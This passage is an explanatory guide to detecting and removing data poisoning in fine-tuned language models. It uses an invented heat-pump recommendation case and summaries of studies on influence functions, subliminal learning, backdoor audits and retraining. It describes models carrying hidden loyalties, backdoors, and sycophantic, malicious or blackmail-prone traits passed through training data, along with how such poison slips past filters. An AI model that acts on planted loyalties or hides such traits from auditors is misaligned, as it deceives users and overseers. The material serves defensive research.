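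Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues for tracking all training data in this tamper-proof way, though the threat it addresses is far more extreme than a heat-pump recommendation. An attacker could give a model a secret loyalty, such as a hidden goal of advancing one person's interests, which the model would then pass on to its successors once AI does most AI research. Under the note's Plan A, a company tracks all its training data, audits the finished model, and prevents anyone from swapping out the deployed model. Tracking stops an attacker from adding unrecorded data, and the company can filter the saved data or use it to guide the audit.

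Plan B leaves out the tracking, and the note's author expects it to eventually be insufficient. Plan C also leaves the deployed model open to swapping, and the author suspects frontier companies are in this position now. If defenders can win only with complete records, companies may have to start building the infrastructure well before the danger arrives, which is part of the argument for acting early.

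Forethought presents this as a rough research note that proposes experiments but reports none. The author thinks such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research. Even Plan A might fail against an attacker who can inspect the model partway through training and tailor harmless-looking data to it, or who can test attacks against the company's filter. The note suggests stricter vetting of data generated during training and limiting who knows how the filter works.

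Tracking defends better against insiders than against Ostrel's maker. A perfect log would record that a page praising the Ostrel 40 came from a heating forum, but not why anyone wrote it. The steward can still use the log to trace a suspicious example to its source and find everything else that came from there.

### Search for text close to each protected message

The steward should search for the product names in the full text of every example, including any reasoning steps, because Chaudhari and colleagues' poisoned examples mentioned the product in the middle of chemistry problems. A search by meaning, using the same kind of numerical representation as the anomaly detectors, can then find questions that omit the names. Both searches should cover the data as it was before deduplication.

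A word search through a fine-tuning set takes minutes, but searching a web crawl by meaning takes much longer because a model has to process every document. The steward may therefore have to search only pages about heating. Reading the results takes the most human time. The steward can run the same search for two other brands to get a baseline.

This step finds direct poison and little else. It would have returned nothing useful from the Phantom Transfer data of Draganov and colleagues.

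### Estimate which examples moved the answer

An influence estimate is a prediction of how much an answer would change if one training example had been missing. A developer could measure this exactly by retraining without the example, but would need a separate run for every example in the dataset. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, approximate the result from one trained model:

$$I(z)=\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\log P(r\mid m)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\log P(z).$$

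As before, $m$ is the protected message, $r$ is the response under suspicion, and each gradient lists how small changes in the parameters would affect a log-probability. There are $n$ training examples, and $z$ is the one being scored. The score $I(z)$ is roughly how much $\log P(r\mid m)$ would fall if the developer removed $z$ and retrained.

The new part is $H$, which describes how sharply the average training loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. The more weakly the rest of the data constrains a parameter, the further one example can move it, so multiplying by $H^{-1}$ gives weakly constrained parameters more weight.

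A hypothetical model has two parameters and 100 training examples. The gradient for "buy the Ostrel" is $(2,1)$. The loss curves sharply along the first parameter, with $H=4$, and gently along the second, with $H=0.5$.

| Training example | Its gradient | Product without $H$ | Product with $H^{-1}$ | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post recommending the Ostrel | $(3,1)$ | $6+1=7$ | $6/4+1/0.5=3.5$ | 0.035 |
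| Article on soundproofing | $(1,3)$ | $2+3=5$ | $2/4+3/0.5=6.5$ | 0.065 |

If the model recommends the Ostrel 60% of the time, removing the forum post would lower that to about 57.9%, and removing the article to about 56.2%. The article has the larger effect even though it has nothing to do with the question, which is why influence estimates can find examples that a text search misses.

Real models have too many parameters to calculate $H$ in full, so Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function*, approximated it with EK-FAC to look for poison among 50,000 fine-tuning examples. About 1,000 of them taught a small T5 model to treat text mentioning James Bond as positive. Li calculated each example's average influence on a set of test inputs, reversed the sentiment, and calculated it again. An ordinary example's influence should change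 sign. Li flagged examples whose influence was strong and kept the same sign, as expected of an example that teaches the model to answer "positive" regardless of the text.

The method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 (3.5%) were poisoned. Because 2% of the whole dataset was poisoned, picking 653 examples at random would have found about 13. About 977 other poisoned examples stayed in the dataset. Yet when Li removed the flagged examples and retrained, the model's answers on the affected tasks were nearly the same as after clean training. Li argues that most examples have almost no influence, so removing the few influential ones is enough.

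That may be right, but the attack was weak to begin with. It raised the share of positive answers across all the test tasks from 62.1% to 64.4%, so there was little to undo. Retraining without 653 random examples would test how much of the recovery came from choosing the right ones. The list is not much use for finding poison to show a human reviewer, because 96.5% of it is false alarms.

The computation took under two hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, but the model was very small. Li describes the method as needing no knowledge of the attack, although the 100 test inputs for the James Bond experiment were the ones with the highest concentration of poison keywords. A steward can use a protected message in place of that knowledge if they have listed the message the attacker chose.

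*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) provides better evidence that influence scores reflect something real. Long and Paulo trained models on lists of random numbers and changed the models' favourite animals by leaving out numbers according to their estimated influence. But the numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between runs of the same recipe with a different random seed or data order. A steward should therefore calculate influence on the model that will answer customers, not on a more convenient smaller one. Influence estimates also score examples one at a time, so a thousand examples that each have a tiny effect may all rank too low for anyone to read.

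### Train with and without a suspect source

If the searches keep pointing to one supplier, the developer can train one model with that supplier's data and another without it, then send both the protected message many times and compare their responses. This is the same comparison that defines poisoning success, applied to all of a supplier's data instead of a single document. It works even if nobody can see what is wrong with the data.

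If the two models recommend the Ostrel at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured over $N$ answers, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{N}}.$$

For rates of 15% and 5% over 200 answers each, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points is unlikely to be sampling noise. It could still come from chance differences between training runs, which were large in some of the backdoor experiments. The developer needs several runs of each kind and, given Clarke and colleagues' results, should train on the full mixture of data.

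Six training runs are feasible for fine-tuning a small model but not for pretraining a large one. For a web source, the developer may have to continue pretraining from a saved checkpoint, which shows only the effect of exposure late in training. The comparison can also miss poison that several suppliers share, because a model trained without one supplier's data still learns the poison from the others. A difference does not prove bad intent, because removing a supplier's honest test reports will also change the answer if they favour the Ostrel.

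### Name a trait that nobody can see in the data

When a source changes the model but its text looks harmless, the steward will want to know what else the model might be learning from it. Three methods published between September and November 2026 are meant to identify a hidden trait without a prior description of it.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the case in which a model with a hidden instruction wrote the data. Let $s^*$ be that instruction. The average loss when the same model tries to predict the data under some other instruction $s$ is

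$$L(s)=\text{constant}+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is a request and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. It is zero only when they match, so the instruction that best predicts the data is the one that produced it. The proof assumes unlimited data with nothing filtered out, and in practice nobody can try every possible instruction.

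SALVE searches for an approximate answer. It keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts 128 blocks of numbers, placed where an instruction would normally go, until the model predicts the dataset well. The model then puts those numbers into words one sentence at a time, and after each round SALVE keeps the four drafts that best help the model predict the data.

In tests on number lists written by models told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE recovered an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. An earlier method that also has the model describe such numbers succeeded in 17, and seven other ways of searching for an instruction succeeded in none. SALVE also found the animal in lists that had failed to pass the preference on to another model, so a hit is a reason to investigate the source but does not prove that the source changed anything.

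SALVE also worked on real preference data. The researchers used 25,000 comparisons selected from 740,000 to make models trained on them sycophantic or malicious. For almost all of the five models they tried, at least one of three attempts recovered an instruction from which another language model could identify the trait. On randomly chosen comparisons, the recovered instructions were nearly always generic and scored close to zero, which suggests few false alarms.

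Hu, Koyejo and Potts studied only datasets built to carry a hidden trait. They warn that the recovered text can include invented material (one instruction about flattery went on to discuss carbohydrates) and that a single instruction may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect. If 1% of a supplier's answers favoured the Ostrel, the recovered instruction could easily describe the supplier's usual tone of voice instead.

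Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, need several datasets written by the same model. They fine-tune the same starting model on each one separately and record how its parameters change. A trait should appear in every change to about the same degree, whereas skills vary with the task. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ measures how the changes vary around it, their method, STIFLE, estimates the direction of the trait as

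$$\hat u\propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta.$$

In the simplest case, this divides each direction's average by its variance, so a small but consistent change can rank above a large but uneven one. For example, a trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100, while a skill with an average of 5 and a variance of 5 scores 1.

To find out what the direction means, the steward pushes the model far along it and reads the answers. In the experiments, a large enough push made the model mention its favourite animal in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, and a larger push produced nonsense. A much smaller push of the same kind removed the preference with little or no loss of task performance. Each time, the team estimated the direction from nine of its ten tasks and tested it on the tenth.

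The method's proof holds only if the trait appears in every dataset more consistently than any skill, the tasks don't require the trait, and the datasets differ enough. The method always returns a direction, even for clean data, so it is a screening tool and a person must judge its results. Egan and colleagues tested it on animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA. They left traits that appear only under certain conditions to future work.

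They argue that a trait too uneven for STIFLE to find is also less worrying, because a model wouldn't reliably inherit it. That makes sense for a general preference but not for a protected message, where the steward is looking for a preference that shows up only when somebody compares two heat pumps.

In late November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested harder data in *GhostBusters*. They note that a language-model judge can often find the responsible examples when a behaviour is obvious from the text, but that this is much harder when the signal is spread thinly across a dataset. They used the Phantom Transfer data, which had survived 11 defences, and report that their method, GradDiff, identified the planted trait without supervision. This is encouraging because it shows that analysing a poisoned dataset as a whole can reveal its subject even when filters have failed. However,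 the researchers chose the data as a controlled test, with both poisoned and clean versions available, and the result doesn't show how often GradDiff would raise a false alarm on a supplier's ordinary answers.

### Test the finished model

The developer should run each protected message and its paraphrases through the finished model many times, with the system prompt the real application will use. This requires little besides computing time. If the suspect response never appears in 300 answers, its true rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1%, only about 5% of such tests would produce no hits. If an unpoisoned model would sometimes give the same response, the developer has to compare the rate with that of a reference model.

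Direct testing covers only the messages on the list. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents an audit that can find a poisoned task the auditor did not suspect. It builds on the PoisonForge attacks, which plant content in answers to one kind of request. The auditor needs the model from before fine-tuning and a list of possible tasks, but not the training data.

The audit first measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's next-word predictions on each of 141 tasks, and keeps the three tasks with the largest changes. For each of these, it samples 90 answers from the original model and 90 from the fine-tuned one. If a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's, the audit reports poisoning.

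| What the researchers audited | Result |
|---|---|
| 108 poisoned Llama models | Named the right task for 56 |
| The 53 of those whose attack worked at least 60% of the time | Named the right task for 45 |
| 108 poisoned Qwen models | Named the right task for 61 |
| The Llama models, with the test requests reworded | Named the right task for 34, against 55 in the same run with the original wording |
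| The Llama models, with the poisoned task missing from the list | Declared 100 clean and named a wrong task for 8 |
| 30 clean models | Flagged 1 |

The low false-alarm rate comes mostly from comparing the two models. Without that comparison, the second stage detected 107 of the 108 Llama models when given the task to check, but raised alarms in 96 of 430 checks on clean models. The shortlist also reduces false alarms and saves time, since checking all 141 tasks took about 31 times as long and flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

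These are good results for an audit done without looking at the training data, but an alarm would still need checking. If one in 100 of the fine-tuned models a company receives were poisoned, then with the Llama detection rate of 52% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 30, only about 14% of flagged models would be poisoned. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm in that test.

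A more basic problem with using the audit on the heat-pump question is that it excludes words that appear in the request or in the original model's answers, and a customer comparing the two products has already written "Ostrel". A fine-tuned model could switch from recommending the Halvmark to recommending the Ostrel every time without using any new words. The audit is better suited to an open request for heating advice, where the brand would be new. Even there, it could miss an attack that put the Ostrel in 40% of answers.

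Examining a model's internal activity does not necessarily help. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea found that differences in predictions placed the poisoned task in the top three for 73 of the 108 Llama models, while differences in internal activity did so for 25 or 29, depending on what they measured. Shone and Dunlap (2026) had more success comparing individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, and report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

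Backdoors with unknown triggers remain hard to find. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques and found that some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably elicited the backdoor behavior. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger when they already knew what the backdoored model would do. Their approach worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Asking a language model to review transcripts isn't dependable either, since only one of 22 alarms was correct in Lai and colleagues' study.

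### Remove the source and retrain

Once the evidence against a source is strong enough, the developer should remove the source, return to a checkpoint saved before it entered training, and retrain. This may take hours for a fine-tuning batch, but for a web source used early in pretraining it could mean repeating most of the work, which makes repairing the existing model attractive.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested one such repair on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried to switch off the backdoors with activation steering, which adds a fixed push to a model's internal values as it runs. A push built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models worked no better than one in a random direction. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A push based on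 the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so a developer who tries any repair of this kind should read the repaired model's ordinary answers as well as check its scores.

Deleting only the examples that look bad may not remove the trait from a source. *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* considers whether some of the remaining examples show the trait too mildly for a filter to catch, or carry it through subliminal learning. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda cite earlier work by Conmy in which a tendency towards blackmail and political censorship passed from one model to another even after the documents that obviously displayed it were filtered out. This is another reason to drop the whole source,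 along with other data written by the same model. That other data can be identified only if the records name the model that wrote it.

Removing a source doesn't help if the poison was already in the starting model. The developer also loses whatever the model learned from the source's clean data, and has to repeat the tests on the retrained model.

### The heat-pump question from start to finish

Suppose the shop's developer fine-tunes an open model on 20,000 examples, some written by the shop and the rest bought from six suppliers. The protected list has five ways of asking for a choice between the Halvmark 6 and the Ostrel 40. All figures in this example are invented.

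According to the records, one supplier delivered 1,500 answers about home heating without naming the writers. The word "Ostrel" appears in 46 examples, 38 from the shop's product pages and 8 from that supplier's answers about insulation and radiators. When the developer estimates which examples most favour the Ostrel, 60 of the top 200 come from the supplier. It wrote 7.5% of the data, so one would expect about 15.

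A heating specialist's answers ought to influence a heating question, so none of this is proof. The developer trains three models with the batch and three without it, and collects 400 answers to each wording from every model. The models trained with the batch recommend the Ostrel in 34%, 29% and 37% of answers, compared with 8%, 11% and 9% for those trained without it. The developer drops the entire batch, including the answers that never mention the brand, and picks one of the models trained without it as the candidate for release.

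The developer should have decided in advance when to stop. A search for suspicious examples never runs out, because some text is always closest to the message and some example always has the highest influence score. The rule should depend mainly on the model's answers. Here, the developer stops when both of these are true:

- People have read every example that names the Ostrel and the 200 most influential examples for each wording.
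- For every wording, the candidate recommends the Ostrel at most 10 percentage points more often than a reference model fine-tuned only on the shop's own data.

With 400 answers from each model and rates of 10% and 20%, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points, so a 10-point gap would stand out. Testing five wordings makes it more likely that at least one fails by chance, so the developer repeats any failed test with fresh answers before acting on it. If a wording still fails after two rounds of removing sources and retraining, the shop stops using the model for that question and shows customers a comparison written by a person.

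The developer then files a record of what the search left out:

| Not tested | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The open model's pretraining data | Someone may have planted a preference before the developer downloaded the model. The reference model would share it, so the comparison would not reveal it. |
| Differences of less than 10 points | A small push towards the Ostrel could affect many customers without failing the test. |
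| Long or emotional conversations | The model may behave differently with an anxious or angry customer. |
| Questions about running costs and repairs | The model might favour the Ostrel without recommending it outright. |
| Hidden traits in the five remaining suppliers' data | The developer did not run SALVE or a similar method on those batches. |
| Any later version of the model | New training data could change the answer, so the result applies only to the version tested. |
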